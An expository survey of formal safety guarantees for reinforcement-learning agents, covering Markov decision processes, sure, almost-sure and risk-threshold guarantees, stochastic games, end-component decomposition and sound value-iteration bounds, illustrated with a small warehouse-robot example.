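# Formal safety guarantees for reinforcement-learning agents: end components, stochastic games and shields

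## Agents, environments and the meanings of a safety threshold

Reinforcement learning is a method of training software by trial and reward. An agent, such as a robot's control program, chooses an action, and its environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Over many attempts, the agent learns a rule for choosing actions that earns high reward. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) list driving, manufacturing, trading and healthcare among the method's uses, and point out that it comes with no safety guarantee during or after learning. The agent has to try actions to find out what they do, and some of them do harm. Once trained, it makes the best choices it knows of, but these may not be safe.

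A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof about a reinforcement-learning agent, such as a proof that a drone never hits a building or that the probability of a collision stays below one in a thousand. The proof concerns a model of the environment, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the model. Most of the theory comes from probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely a system with random behaviour is to meet a specification, and from the study of games on graphs. Much of the theory relies on end components, the regions of a model where an agent can remain forever. Engineers can enforce the resulting bounds with shields, which block or replace unsafe actions.

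Each guarantee refers to a safety threshold, which is a limit on some outcome, such as the maximum permitted risk or minimum long-run reward. The limit may apply to every possible course of events, to nearly all of them, or only to their average. A policy that meets the limit in one of these senses can fail badly in another.

### The model and a small example

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and each action available there, a probability distribution over next states. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Even modest problems produce large models. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the model checker Storm, uses the example of a children's board game in which players pick fruit before a raven arrives.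 The full game has around 22,500 states, while a version with two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and a shorter path for the raven has 90 states.

The running example here is a much smaller MDP. A warehouse robot starts in the state "dock", where the only action is "go", which leads to "aisle". In "aisle" the robot can choose "back", which leads to "dock", or "cross", which leads to "goal" with probability 0.9 and to "crash" with probability 0.1. A robot that enters "goal" or "crash" stays there. "Crash" is the only unsafe state, and the robot's risk is the probability that it ever reaches it.

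A policy, called a strategy in the literature on games, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may be random and may depend on the past. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) distinguishes memoryless policies, which depend only on the current state, from finite-memory policies, which use a bounded part of the past, and infinite-memory policies, which may use all of it.

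Fixing a policy turns the model into a Markov chain, in which chance alone determines what happens next. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin on each visit to the aisle and crosses on heads. From "aisle" the chain then moves to "dock" with probability 0.5, to "goal" with 0.45 and to "crash" with 0.05. A run is one infinite sequence of states, and the probability of any finite beginning of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For example, the probability that a run begins dock, aisle, dock, aisle, crash is 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.025. Adding up all the ways to crash gives 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.0125 + … = 0.1. The robot keeps returning to the aisle until it crosses, so its risk is the same as if it had crossed on the first visit.

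Under any policy, this robot has some probability x of ever crossing. It can cross at most once, so its chance of reaching the goal is 0.9x and its risk is 0.1x. The highest chance of reaching the goal is therefore 0.9 and the lowest risk is 0, and no policy achieves both. If a memoryless policy crosses with any positive probability per visit, then x = 1, so memoryless policies achieve only the two extremes and anything in between needs memory. To hold the risk at exactly 0.05, the robot can toss its coin once, on the first visit, then cross on heads, or go back and never cross on tails.

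### What training maximises

Standard textbooks define the aim of reinforcement learning as maximising the expected total reward, E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T]. The expectation is an average over all the runs a policy can produce, weighted by probability. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, use a lottery to show that this average can be a poor guide to a single run. A player starts with 100 and stakes everything on a fair coin in every round. Heads increases the player's holding by 50% and tails reduces it by 40%. The expected holding grows by 5% a round, so a player who maximises expectation stakes as much as possible.

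After two rounds the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110.25, but three of the four are losses. After ten rounds the expected holding is about 163, while the unluckiest player has 0.60 left. As the game continues, almost every run heads towards zero, and a shrinking share of lucky runs accounts for the whole average. Baumann and colleagues describe an experiment in which proximal policy optimisation, a widely used training algorithm, learned policies less ruinous than staking everything, but the players still ended up with less than they started with.

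The choice of horizon can matter as much as the reward. In another of their examples, a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps and carries a 1% chance per trip that someone in the crowd destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route has the higher expected reward for a single trip, about 89 points against 80. But a destroyed robot earns nothing more, so over 23 or more trips the safe route has the higher expected total. Maximising expected reward can therefore produce either behaviour, without anyone having set a limit on the risk.

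Koenighofer and colleagues observe that adding a penalty for harm gives no safety guarantee. The warehouse robot shows why. Let reaching the goal be worth 1 and let a crash carry a penalty of c. A policy that crosses with probability x has expected reward x(0.9 − 0.1c). If c is below 9, the best policy always crosses, with risk 0.1. If c is above 9, the best policy never crosses. At exactly 9, all policies tie. No penalty therefore makes the policy with risk 0.05 the only optimal one, and a designer who does not know the crash probability cannot calculate that the threshold is 9.

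### Four kinds of guarantee

A designer who wants a bound has to state it separately from the reward. Let φ be the set of acceptable runs, and let f be a number that measures how well a run went. A policy can then offer four kinds of guarantee from a given starting state:

- Sure: every run that the policy allows is in φ.
- Almost-sure: Pr(φ) = 1.
- Risk at most δ: Pr(the run ever reaches an unsafe state) ≤ δ.
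- Expected value at least β: E(f) ≥ β.

Berthon, Randour and Raskin (2017), in *Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, explain that a sure guarantee ignores the probabilities and treats the environment as hostile. A sure guarantee implies an almost-sure one, as *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) notes, but the converse fails. For example, an agent that repeats an action until it works, with probability one half of success on each attempt, succeeds almost surely, because the chance that the first n attempts all fail is 1/2ⁿ, which tends to zero. Success is not sure, because the run in which every attempt fails is still possible, although it has probability zero. Berthon and colleagues construct an MDP around a similar gamble, in which a single policy can secure one objective surely and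 another almost surely, but no policy secures both surely.

For the safety specification "never enter an unsafe state", zero risk usually means that no unsafe run exists. A run that breaks the specification does so after finitely many steps, and the probability of those steps is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so a single such run makes the risk positive. This argument requires the model to give a positive probability to everything the environment can do. *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2013) deliberately drops that assumption and allows moves of probability zero, because a statistical model of an environment may leave out actions that a hostile one would take. A policy can then have a calculated risk of zero and still permit a run that enters an unsafe state.

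Limit-sure satisfaction is slightly weaker than almost-sure satisfaction. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines it as requiring that, for every ε > 0, some policy satisfies φ with probability at least 1 − ε. The policy may depend on ε, so there may be no single policy that satisfies φ with probability one.

A risk threshold needs a time horizon. A machine with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failure at each step has a 63% chance of failing within a thousand steps and will eventually fail with probability one. With no time limit, its risk therefore exceeds any threshold δ below 1. For this reason, Koenighofer and colleagues often bound the risk over a finite number of steps, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery. They also explain that a definition in terms of unsafe states can cover rules such as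 "reach the target within 30 minutes". Standard constructions turn such a rule into an automaton that tracks progress towards a violation. When the automaton is combined with the model, any violation appears as an unsafe state.

### Thresholds on averages

Some safety requirements concern a quantity that builds up over time, which can be averaged in two ways that are easy to confuse. The mean payoff of a run is its long-run average reward per step, formally the lower limit of (r₀ + … + rₙ₋₁)/n as n grows. It averages over time within a single run, whereas an expectation averages over runs. A designer can therefore require the mean payoff to meet a threshold surely, almost surely or in expectation. *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes* (Gaba and Guha, 2025) shows that even the sure requirement allows long stretches with little or no reward.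 A power plant that produces 240 megawatts for one hour each day and nothing for the rest averages 10 megawatts. It meets a 10-megawatt threshold on every run, but without storage it cannot keep a hospital running. The paper tightens the requirement by averaging over a short window that slides along the run.

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning more often bound an expected cost. The agent maximises expected reward while keeping the expected total of some harmful quantity below a limit d. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven ways to formulate a safety constraint and describes this one as among the most popular. It is popular partly because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so familiar training methods carry over. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026)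 imposes the limit on every training episode as well as on the final policy, and proves under stated assumptions that its algorithm respects the limit with high probability. This is hard to guarantee because the agent does not know how its environment works when it begins. The limit still applies only to expected cost, so if an episode can cost up to 100 and the limit is 1, a policy may incur the full 100 in one episode out of every hundred.

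An expected cost can nonetheless imply a bound on risk. The probability of visiting an unsafe state at least once is never larger than the expected number of visits:

Pr(at least one unsafe visit) ≤ E(number of unsafe visits).

Wachi and colleagues describe how earlier work used this inequality to replace a constraint on risk, which is hard to handle directly, with a constraint on a sum. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the risk limit δ in the cost itself. For an episode with time steps 0 to T, each unsafe step costs 1 − δ/(T+1) and each safe step costs −δ/(T+1). The total is the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so an expected total of zero or less keeps the risk at or below δ. If the algorithm discounts later costs by a factor γ < 1 per step, the risk can exceed δ by an amount of order δT(1 − γ).

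A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps also limits risk, but the converse does not hold. If the warehouse robot crosses on its first visit, its risk is 0.1. A crash is permanent, so a crashed robot is in an unsafe state at every later step. In an episode with steps 0 to 100, a crash would leave it there for 99 steps, so the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1 × 99 = 9.9. A limit of 0.1 on that number forbids the policy, although a limit of 0.1 on risk would allow it. The substitute constraint is safe but can be very conservative when harm lasts.

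### Environments that choose

An MDP models the environment as random, with known probabilities. Sometimes there is no data to estimate those probabilities, or part of the environment consists of people or machines with their own goals. A two-player game instead models the environment as an opponent. Koenighofer and colleagues illustrate the change with a drone in the wind. In the MDP, a drone that flies north ends up either directly north or to the north-east, each with some probability. In the game, the drone chooses north and the opponent then picks which of those two cells it enters, with no probabilities attached.

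Two-player games are the natural model for sure guarantees. Gaba and Guha use the fact that an agent can surely guarantee an objective from exactly those MDP states from which it wins the corresponding game. In the warehouse robot's game, an opponent would send every crossing to "crash", so the robot can surely avoid a crash only by never crossing. It therefore cannot guarantee reaching the goal, and its chance of doing so falls from 0.9 in the MDP to 0 in the game.

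A guarantee that needs no probabilities has to assume the worst case. Koenighofer and colleagues give the example of a sensor that rarely fails. Leaving failures out of the model is too optimistic, but assuming that the sensor fails whenever failure would do the most harm is too pessimistic to produce a useful controller. They recommend a probabilistic model, the MDP, for such a component, which suits almost-sure guarantees and thresholds on risk or expected value. But Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2014) note in *Expectations or Guarantees?* that a policy with a good expectation in an MDP may be terrible in unlikely but possible situations.

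A stochastic game includes both an opponent and chance. In a warehouse, the designer might measure how often wheels slip and model slipping as chance, while letting the opponent decide where people walk. The other models are special cases of stochastic games. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026), which considers games whose payoff depends on the final state reached, defines an MDP as such a game with one player and a Markov chain as one with no players.

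The central quantity in a stochastic game is its value, the best result that a player can secure against every opponent. For an agent trying to reach a set of target states T, *Widest Path Games and Maximality Inheritance in Bounded Value Iteration* (2025) defines the value at a state as

V = max over the agent's policies of min over the opponent's policies of Pr(reach T),

and taking the minimum first gives the same number. The agent therefore loses nothing by announcing its policy in advance. For safety the roles reverse: T is the set of unsafe states, the agent minimises the probability of reaching it and the opponent maximises it. The value is then the lowest risk that the agent can secure, and a threshold δ is achievable against every opponent exactly when that value is at most δ. Stochastic games thus suit thresholds on risk or expected value that must hold whatever the opponent does,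 provided that the probabilities left in the model are right.

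## End components: where an agent can stay forever

Many guarantees have no time limit. A robot may have to avoid crashes forever, return to its dock again and again, or keep its long-run average reward above a threshold. Whether it succeeds depends on where it eventually settles, and in an MDP with finitely many states it can settle only in an end component.

### Definition

An end component is a set of states T together with a set of actions A, with at least one action for each state in T. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2019), in *Of Cores*, give two conditions:

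- T is closed under A: an action in A never leads out of T, even with a small probability.
- T is strongly connected: from each state in T, the agent can reach every other by a path that stays in T and uses only actions in A.

In the warehouse robot's MDP, "dock" and "aisle" form an end component with the actions "go" and "back". "Go" leads only to the aisle and "back" only to the dock, so the set is closed and the robot can reach each state from the other. "Cross" is an exit: it leads to "goal" or "crash", so the set would no longer be closed if it were added. "Goal" and "crash" are end components of one state each, since a robot that enters either one stays there. The dock alone is not an end component, because its only action leads to the aisle.

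An agent in an end component is sure to stay there if it chooses only actions in A. If it picks among them at random, it also visits every state in T infinitely often with probability one. The definition depends only on which transitions have a positive probability, not on the sizes of those probabilities. Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues (2018) point out in *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* that the same is true of whether an agent can almost surely reach a target, or several targets in a given order.

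### Where runs settle

The central theorem comes from Luca de Alfaro's 1997 doctoral thesis. Under any policy, the states a run visits infinitely often and the actions it takes infinitely often in them form an end component with probability one.

To prove this, take a run and collect the state-action pairs that occur infinitely often. Suppose the collection includes action a in state s, and that each time the agent takes a in s, it moves to state t with probability p > 0, whatever happened before. The chance of missing t on k consecutive tries is (1 − p)ᵏ, which tends to zero, so with probability one the run also visits t infinitely often. The collection is therefore closed. It is also strongly connected. Every pair outside it occurs only finitely often, so after some point the run uses only pairs inside it. For any two states s and t in the collection, the run visits s after that point and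 t later, and the steps between these visits form a path from s to t that uses only collected actions.

The words "with probability one" are necessary. If each crossing had a 50% chance of failing and leaving the robot in the aisle, the robot could stay there forever because every crossing failed. Such a run would have probability zero, but it would be possible even though "aisle" with "cross" is not closed.

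The theorem means that an agent can stay safe forever only by settling in an end component without unsafe states. If there is none, every policy has risk 1. The machine with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure per step has no such component, because every action may lead to failure and so no set of working states is closed. If safe end components exist, the lowest possible risk is one minus the highest probability of reaching one of them without passing through an unsafe state.

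### Maximal end components and long-run reward

A small model can have many end components. Suppose a hub connects to ten rooms, and the agent can enter any room and come back. The hub and any non-empty selection of rooms form an end component, so there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 of them. *An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (2011) notes that the union of two end components that share a state is also an end component. The union is still closed, and the shared state connects the two parts. Each state therefore belongs to at most one maximal end component. In this example, the hub and all ten rooms form a single maximal end component.

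This makes long-run reward much easier to analyse. The mean payoff of a run does not depend on any finite part of it: if each reward is at most R, the first k steps add at most kR/n to the average over n steps, and this tends to zero. Inside a maximal end component M, the agent can travel from any state to any other with probability one, at no cost to the average. The best mean payoff available in M is therefore the same from every starting state, and can be written v(M). Since almost every run settles in some maximal end component, the best expected mean payoff from a state s is

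V(s) = max over policies of Σ_M Pr(the run eventually stays in M) × v(M).

Ashok, Chatterjee and colleagues turn this formula into an algorithm in *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2017). The algorithm first estimates v(M) separately for each maximal end component. It then merges each component into a single state, keeps the exits as that state's actions, and works out which components the agent should try to reach.

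Suppose the warehouse robot earns 2 for each "back", 3 for each step at the goal and nothing otherwise. Shuttling between dock and aisle has a mean payoff of 1, staying at the goal has 3 and staying in the crash state has 0. A robot that crosses with probability x expects (1 − x) × 1 + 0.9x × 3 = 1 + 1.7x. With no limit on risk, it should always cross, which gives 2.7. If its probability of crashing must not exceed 0.05, then x can be at most 0.5 and the best expected value is 1.85. An agent that must also meet a worst-case threshold on every run has fewer components to choose from. These are the winning end components, covered in a later section.

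End components also show when two long-run goals compete. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) considers an agent that should keep servicing certain locations and return to a charging station infinitely often with at least a given probability. If a location and the station lie in one end component, the agent can visit both forever. It has to trade one goal against the other only if the location and the station lie in different components and it cannot keep moving between them. A deterministic memoryless policy may be unable to alternate, because it always takes the same action in the same state. Wagner and colleagues prove that a policy needs only one bit of memory, recording which target the agent visited last, if the agent can also choose at random between two such policies at the start.

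### Finding the maximal end components

The standard algorithm follows the definition closely. Bansal and Singh (2025), in *INTERLEAVE*, describe it as a loop:

1. Draw the graph of the MDP, with an edge for every transition of positive probability, and find its strongly connected components, the largest sets of states that can all reach one another.
2. In each component, delete every action that may lead out of it. If a state has no actions left, delete the state and every action that may lead to it.
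3. If a component lost nothing, output it as a maximal end component. Otherwise return to step 1 with what remains of it.

The deletions never remove an action that an end component uses. If an action in state s may lead to a state t outside the component, then s and t cannot both reach each other. An end component that used the action would have to contain both states, with paths in each direction, so none can use it.

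For the warehouse robot, step 1 finds {dock, aisle}, {goal} and {crash}. No action leaves {goal} or {crash}, so the algorithm outputs both. The action "cross" can leave {dock, aisle}, so the algorithm deletes that action. In the second round, "go" and "back" still connect the two states and neither action leaves them, so the algorithm outputs {dock, aisle} as the third maximal end component.

Now suppose that "back" has a tiny probability ε of causing a crash. Both actions in the aisle may then leave {dock, aisle}, so the algorithm deletes them and then the aisle. "Go" leads only to the aisle, so the algorithm deletes it too, followed by the dock. Only "goal" and "crash" remain. For every ε above zero, a robot that goes back forever will crash with probability one, and the lowest achievable risk jumps from 0 to 0.1, which the robot attains by crossing on its first visit. The change is much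 smaller over a limited time. If ε is one in a million, going back a thousand times carries a risk of about 0.001.

A guarantee for unlimited time can therefore depend on whether a probability is exactly zero, which is hard to establish from data. A transition of probability p typically appears only after about 1/p samples. Wagner and colleagues present a learning algorithm that first identifies the maximal end components. The number of samples it needs grows with 1/p, where p is here a lower bound on certain non-zero transition probabilities. They prove that no algorithm for their problem can avoid this dependence.

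### How fast the decomposition runs

The running time depends on the number of vertices n and edges m in a graph where each action with a random outcome has its own vertex. Finding strongly connected components takes time proportional to the size of the graph, and each extra round removes at least one vertex, so the loop above needs at most on the order of nm steps. Two faster algorithms lowered the bound to m·n^(2/3) and to n². The n² algorithm, from the 2011 paper on Büchi games, has the better bound when m exceeds n^(4/3).

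Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues (2019), in *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs*, reduced the expected time to order m log⁴ n. Any algorithm has to read the whole graph, so only the logarithmic factors can be improved. Their method looks for strongly connected components with no outgoing edges, which are always maximal end components. It outputs these components, then removes them along with every action that may lead to them and every state left with no actions. A data structure updates the remaining strongly connected components as edges disappear, which is much faster than recomputing them.

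That data structure makes random choices, and Chatterjee and colleagues left open whether a deterministic algorithm could improve on the older bounds. *Almost-Linear Time Algorithms for Decremental Graphs* (2024) gives a deterministic replacement with total time m·e^(O((log m)^(5/6) log log m)). The rest of the 2019 algorithm is already deterministic, so substituting the new routine makes the whole decomposition deterministic and keeps it almost-linear. The improvement is asymptotic. For a graph with a billion edges, the factor multiplying m would exceed a billion even if the hidden constant were 1.

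Model checkers often store sets of states as binary decision diagrams, compact graphs that can represent very large sets. Algorithms are then compared by how many operations they perform on whole sets. The standard loop needs on the order of n² operations. *Symbolic Time and Space Tradeoffs for Probabilistic Verification* (2021) gives an algorithm that needs only about n^1.5 but stores about √n sets at once. Bansal and Singh cite an earlier evaluation in which the standard loop outperformed algorithms with better worst-case bounds. Their algorithm also needs n² operations in the worst case, but it deletes actions while it is still searching for strongly connected components. With a limit of four minutes per model, it solved 19 more of 368 benchmark models than the standard loop, and it was 3.81 times as fast on average on the 149 that both solved.

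For models too large to explore in full, Křetínský and Meggendorfer propose restricting the analysis to a core, a set of states that the system leaves with probability below ε under every policy. Ignoring everything else changes the maximum probability of reaching a target by less than ε. In their example of an aircraft, cosmic radiation flips a critical bit with probability 10⁻¹⁰, so the analysis can skip the many states of the recovery procedure. This doesn't reduce the number of states to analyse inside an end component, because the agent can reach every state there with probability one, so a model that consists of one large end component has no core smaller than the model itself.

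*Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) extends the decomposition to models with uncertain transition probabilities, which may lie anywhere in given sets. The algorithm solves on the order of |S|³ linear programs for |S| states to find out which moves are possible, so it still runs in polynomial time.

### Checking temporal-logic specifications

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about runs, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "next". *Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular Specifications on Continuous-Time MDP* (Falah, Guha and Trivedi, 2023) uses it to specify that a Mars rover must always avoid a crevasse and visit certain exploration zones infinitely often. One action takes the rover to a zone but has a small chance of ending in the crevasse, while another route is slower but safe. To maximise the probability of meeting the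 specification, the rover should always take the safe route, however small the chance of an accident. If the goal is instead to maximise the expected time that a fleet of drones spends in the zones, it is better to start with the risky action.

As with the 30-minute rule in the previous section, we first translate the specification into an automaton that tracks the run. A deterministic Rabin automaton has a finite set of states and a list of pairs (Aᵢ, Rᵢ), where Aᵢ and Rᵢ are sets of states. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, it visits Aᵢ infinitely often and Rᵢ only finitely often.

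The second step combines the automaton with the MDP into a product whose states are pairs (s, q), where s is a state of the MDP and q is a state of the automaton. The agent's actions and their probabilities stay the same, and q changes according to what the agent does.

Suppose the robot must reach the goal, but only after returning to the dock at least once. The automaton starts in "waiting", moves to "returned" when the robot goes back, and moves to "done" if the robot then reaches the goal. Its single pair has A = {done} and an empty R. In the product, the dock and aisle with "waiting" do not form an end component, because "back" moves the automaton to "returned" and it can never go back to "waiting". The goal now appears twice, once with "waiting" and once with "done", and only the second satisfies the specification.

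The third step finds the accepting end components, those that contain a state from some Aᵢ and none from the matching Rᵢ. A maximal end component may fail this test and still contain a smaller one that passes. For each pair, the algorithm therefore deletes the states in Rᵢ first, decomposes what is left, and keeps the components that contain a state from Aᵢ. By de Alfaro's theorem, almost every run settles in an end component, and it meets the specification exactly when that component is accepting. Once the agent enters an accepting component, it can stay and visit every state infinitely often. Hence

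max Pr(the run meets the specification) = max Pr(the run reaches an accepting end component).

For the robot this is 0.9, which it achieves by going back once and crossing on its second visit to the aisle. Crossing on the first visit gives the same chance of reaching the goal but never satisfies the specification.

An agent trained with a reward of 1 for every step in an accepting end component can still violate such a specification, as Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation*. Suppose the robot must return to the dock infinitely often and has an extra action, "wait", in the aisle. The dock and aisle together are an accepting component, so a robot that waits in the aisle forever collects full reward but violates the specification. Their solution uses rewards that depend on a finite memory of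 the run and give the full amount only if the agent commits to a small accepting component with one action per state. They also prove that rewards without memory cannot work in general. For example, a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once gets the same long-run average reward if it never visits, because a single visit does not affect the average.

The last step is to compute the probability of reaching the accepting components. The 2019 algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues finds the states where this probability is one in near-linear expected time. Probabilities between zero and one require numerical methods, but the upper bounds these methods compute can stay too high inside end components, however long the computation runs.

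## Computing bounds that can be trusted

To check whether any policy keeps the risk at or below δ, a program has to compute the lowest achievable risk or a proven upper bound on it. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can compute the lowest risk exactly in polynomial time. But it often performs worse than other methods once a model has more than a few thousand states, as Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*. The model checkers PRISM and Storm therefore use variants of value iteration by default. These produce approximations, which can support a guarantee only if the size of the error is known.

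### Value iteration and its stopping rule

Value iteration keeps an estimate x(s) for each state s. To compute the highest probability of reaching a target, it starts with 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else. It then repeats the Bellman update, which recomputes each state's estimate from the estimates of its possible next states:

new x(s) = max over actions a of Σ_t P(s, a, t) × x(t),

where P(s, a, t) is the probability that action a leads from s to t. For the lowest probability, a minimum replaces the maximum. After k updates, x(s) is the best probability of reaching the target within k steps. The estimates therefore rise towards the true values and never exceed them.

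A common rule is to stop value iteration when no estimate changes by more than some small ε, such as 10⁻⁶. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) uses this rule. It is sound when the discount factor γ is below 1, because each update then multiplies the distance to the true values by at most γ. The remaining error is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the last change, or 99 times for γ = 0.99. The probability of ever reaching a state involves no discounting, so γ = 1 and the formula gives no bound.

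Suppose a robot on ice has only one action, which is to try to cross an aisle. Each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of moving it. If it moves, it reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and crashes with probability 0.1. Otherwise it stays where it is. It will eventually move, so its true risk of crashing is 0.1. The first Bellman update raises the estimated risk from 0 to 10⁻⁷. A program that stops when an update changes the estimate by less than 10⁻⁶ will stop here and report a risk of 10⁻⁷.

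Real model checkers have made errors of this kind. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) describes a five-state MDP in which the highest probability of reaching the target is exactly 0.75. With ε = 10⁻⁶, both PRISM and Storm returned 0.7248. Tightening ε to 10⁻⁸ gave 0.7497, but a user who did not know the answer could not have told how many digits were right. When the target is an unsafe state, such estimates understate the risk, because they approach the true probability from below.

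A program could instead fix the number of updates in advance. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and colleagues, 2025) gives a worst case on the order of 2ⁿ log(1/ε) updates for n states, and some simple Markov chains need that many. With 50 states, 2ⁿ is about 10¹⁵. Most models need far fewer updates, so a useful stopping rule has to detect when the estimates are good enough.

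### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration adds a second run of value iteration to compute upper bounds. The lower bounds start at 0 and the upper bounds at 1, except in states whose value is already known. A Bellman update never turns a correct bound into a wrong one, so the true value always lies between the two bounds. The program stops when the bounds differ by less than 2ε and returns their midpoint, which is within ε of the true value. Two groups discovered this method independently in the 2010s.

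For the robot on ice, the gap between the upper and lower bounds after k updates is exactly (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᵏ. It takes about 13 million updates to fall to 2 × 10⁻⁶, but the program does not stop too early. On Quatmann and Katoen's example, interval iteration gave a correct answer after roughly 300,000 iterations.

The warehouse robot, which can go back to the dock, defeats this method. To compute its lowest risk, fix "crash" at 1 and "goal" at 0. The update gives the dock the aisle's previous estimate, and gives the aisle the smaller of the dock's previous estimate and 0.1, the risk of crossing. To compute its highest chance of reaching the goal, fix "goal" at 1 and "crash" at 0. The aisle then receives the larger of the dock's previous estimate and 0.9. The bounds develop as follows:

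| Updates | Lowest risk, dock | Lowest risk, aisle | Highest chance of goal, dock | Highest chance of goal, aisle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| 3 and later | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |

The upper bound on the robot's lowest possible risk stays at 0.1, although the robot can avoid all risk by never crossing. The upper bound on its chance of reaching the goal stays at 1, although the true value is 0.9.

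After k updates, the upper bound counts every undecided run as reaching the target. On the ice, undecided runs become rare. In the warehouse, the robot can shuttle between dock and aisle forever and remain undecided. The risk computation counts this shuttling as a crash, which makes crossing, with a risk of 0.1, the better option. The probability of reaching the goal comes out as 1 because that computation counts shuttling as success.

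The same problem can be described more generally in terms of fixed points, which are sets of estimates that a Bellman update leaves unchanged. In a fixed point of the risk computation, the dock and the aisle share a value v that satisfies v = min(v, 0.1), which holds for every v from 0 to 0.1. For the chance of reaching the goal, the condition is v = max(v, 0.9), which holds for every v from 0.9 to 1. The true probability is always the least fixed point. Value iteration converges to the least fixed point from below and to the greatest from above, so the two bounds meet only if there is a single fixed point. Brázdil and colleagues explain that only end components can create more than one.

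### Collapsing end components

The solution is to change the model before the iteration starts. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) gives one transformation for maximum probabilities and another for minimum probabilities. Both assume that a run stops once it reaches the target.

To compute the highest probability of reaching a target, the program merges each maximal end component into a single state that keeps only its exits, as Ashok and colleagues do for long-run rewards. This does not change the answer, because the agent can reach any exit with probability one. A component with no exits gets the value 0, unless it is the target. The dock and aisle become one state whose only action is "cross". A single update gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 for both the lower and the upper bound, so the computation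 is finished.

An agent minimizing its risk can stay in any end component that contains no unsafe state, so its risk there is 0. The program merges all such components into one safe state with value 0. The dock, the aisle and the goal are all part of this state, so both bounds on the robot's risk are 0 before the first update. Keeping the exits instead would wrongly force the robot to cross and give a lowest risk of 0.1.

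In the transformed model, every policy eventually reaches the target or a state with value 0. Kohlen and colleagues use this to bound the number of updates needed. Let η be the smallest positive transition probability, and let I be a number of steps within which every policy has some chance of reaching one of these states, wherever it starts. That chance is at least η^I, so after n × I updates the gap between the bounds is at most (1 − η^I)ⁿ, which tends to zero. This limit can shrink very slowly when I is large, but most models converge much faster than it guarantees.

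Collapsing also prevents a mistake in choosing the policy. In the original model, "back" and "cross" both have the value 0.9 in the aisle, because a robot that goes back can still cross later. A program that breaks the tie arbitrarily might pick "back" every time, and the robot would never reach the goal. The merged state offers only "cross", which corresponds to a policy of travelling to the aisle and crossing there. In games, where an opponent may control part of a component, algorithms such as the one in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) lower the upper bounds instead of collapsing the component. This is called deflating.

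### Faster methods

Interval iteration is slow on the ice because each update closes only a millionth of the gap. Quatmann and Katoen's sound value iteration avoids this by tracking two probabilities for each state: x, that the run reaches the target within k steps, and y, that it is still undecided after k steps. In a Markov chain, let v be the largest true value of any undecided state. For that state, v ≤ x + y × v, so v ≤ x/(1 − y). The largest such ratio over all undecided states is therefore an upper bound u on their values, and by the same argument the smallest is a lower bound l. The true value of each state lies between x + y × l and x + y × u.

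For the robot on ice, one update gives x = 10⁻⁷ and 1 − y = 10⁻⁶. Because there is only one undecided state, both bounds equal the ratio x/(1 − y) = 0.1, which is the exact risk. Interval iteration needed 13 million updates to come close. Quatmann and Katoen also work through a chain with three undecided states, in which all three ratios equal the correct value of 0.75 after three updates.

An MDP is harder, because the best actions depend on u. If the algorithm lowers u, other actions may turn out to have been better, and the new bound may be wrong. In one of Quatmann and Katoen's examples, the true value is 0.5, but the ratios after two updates would give an upper bound of 0.29. Their algorithm therefore records the smallest u for which the chosen actions remain optimal, here 0.75, and does not lower u any further. On 130 benchmark instances with ε = 10⁻⁶, sound value iteration was about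 20% faster than interval iteration on average. It still requires end components to be collapsed.

Optimistic value iteration, which Brázdil and colleagues also describe, computes only lower bounds at first. Once these change little between iterations, it adds a small amount to each lower bound to get candidate upper bounds. If a Bellman update raises none of the candidates, they are correct upper bounds. Otherwise, the algorithm resumes improving the lower bounds and tries new candidates later.

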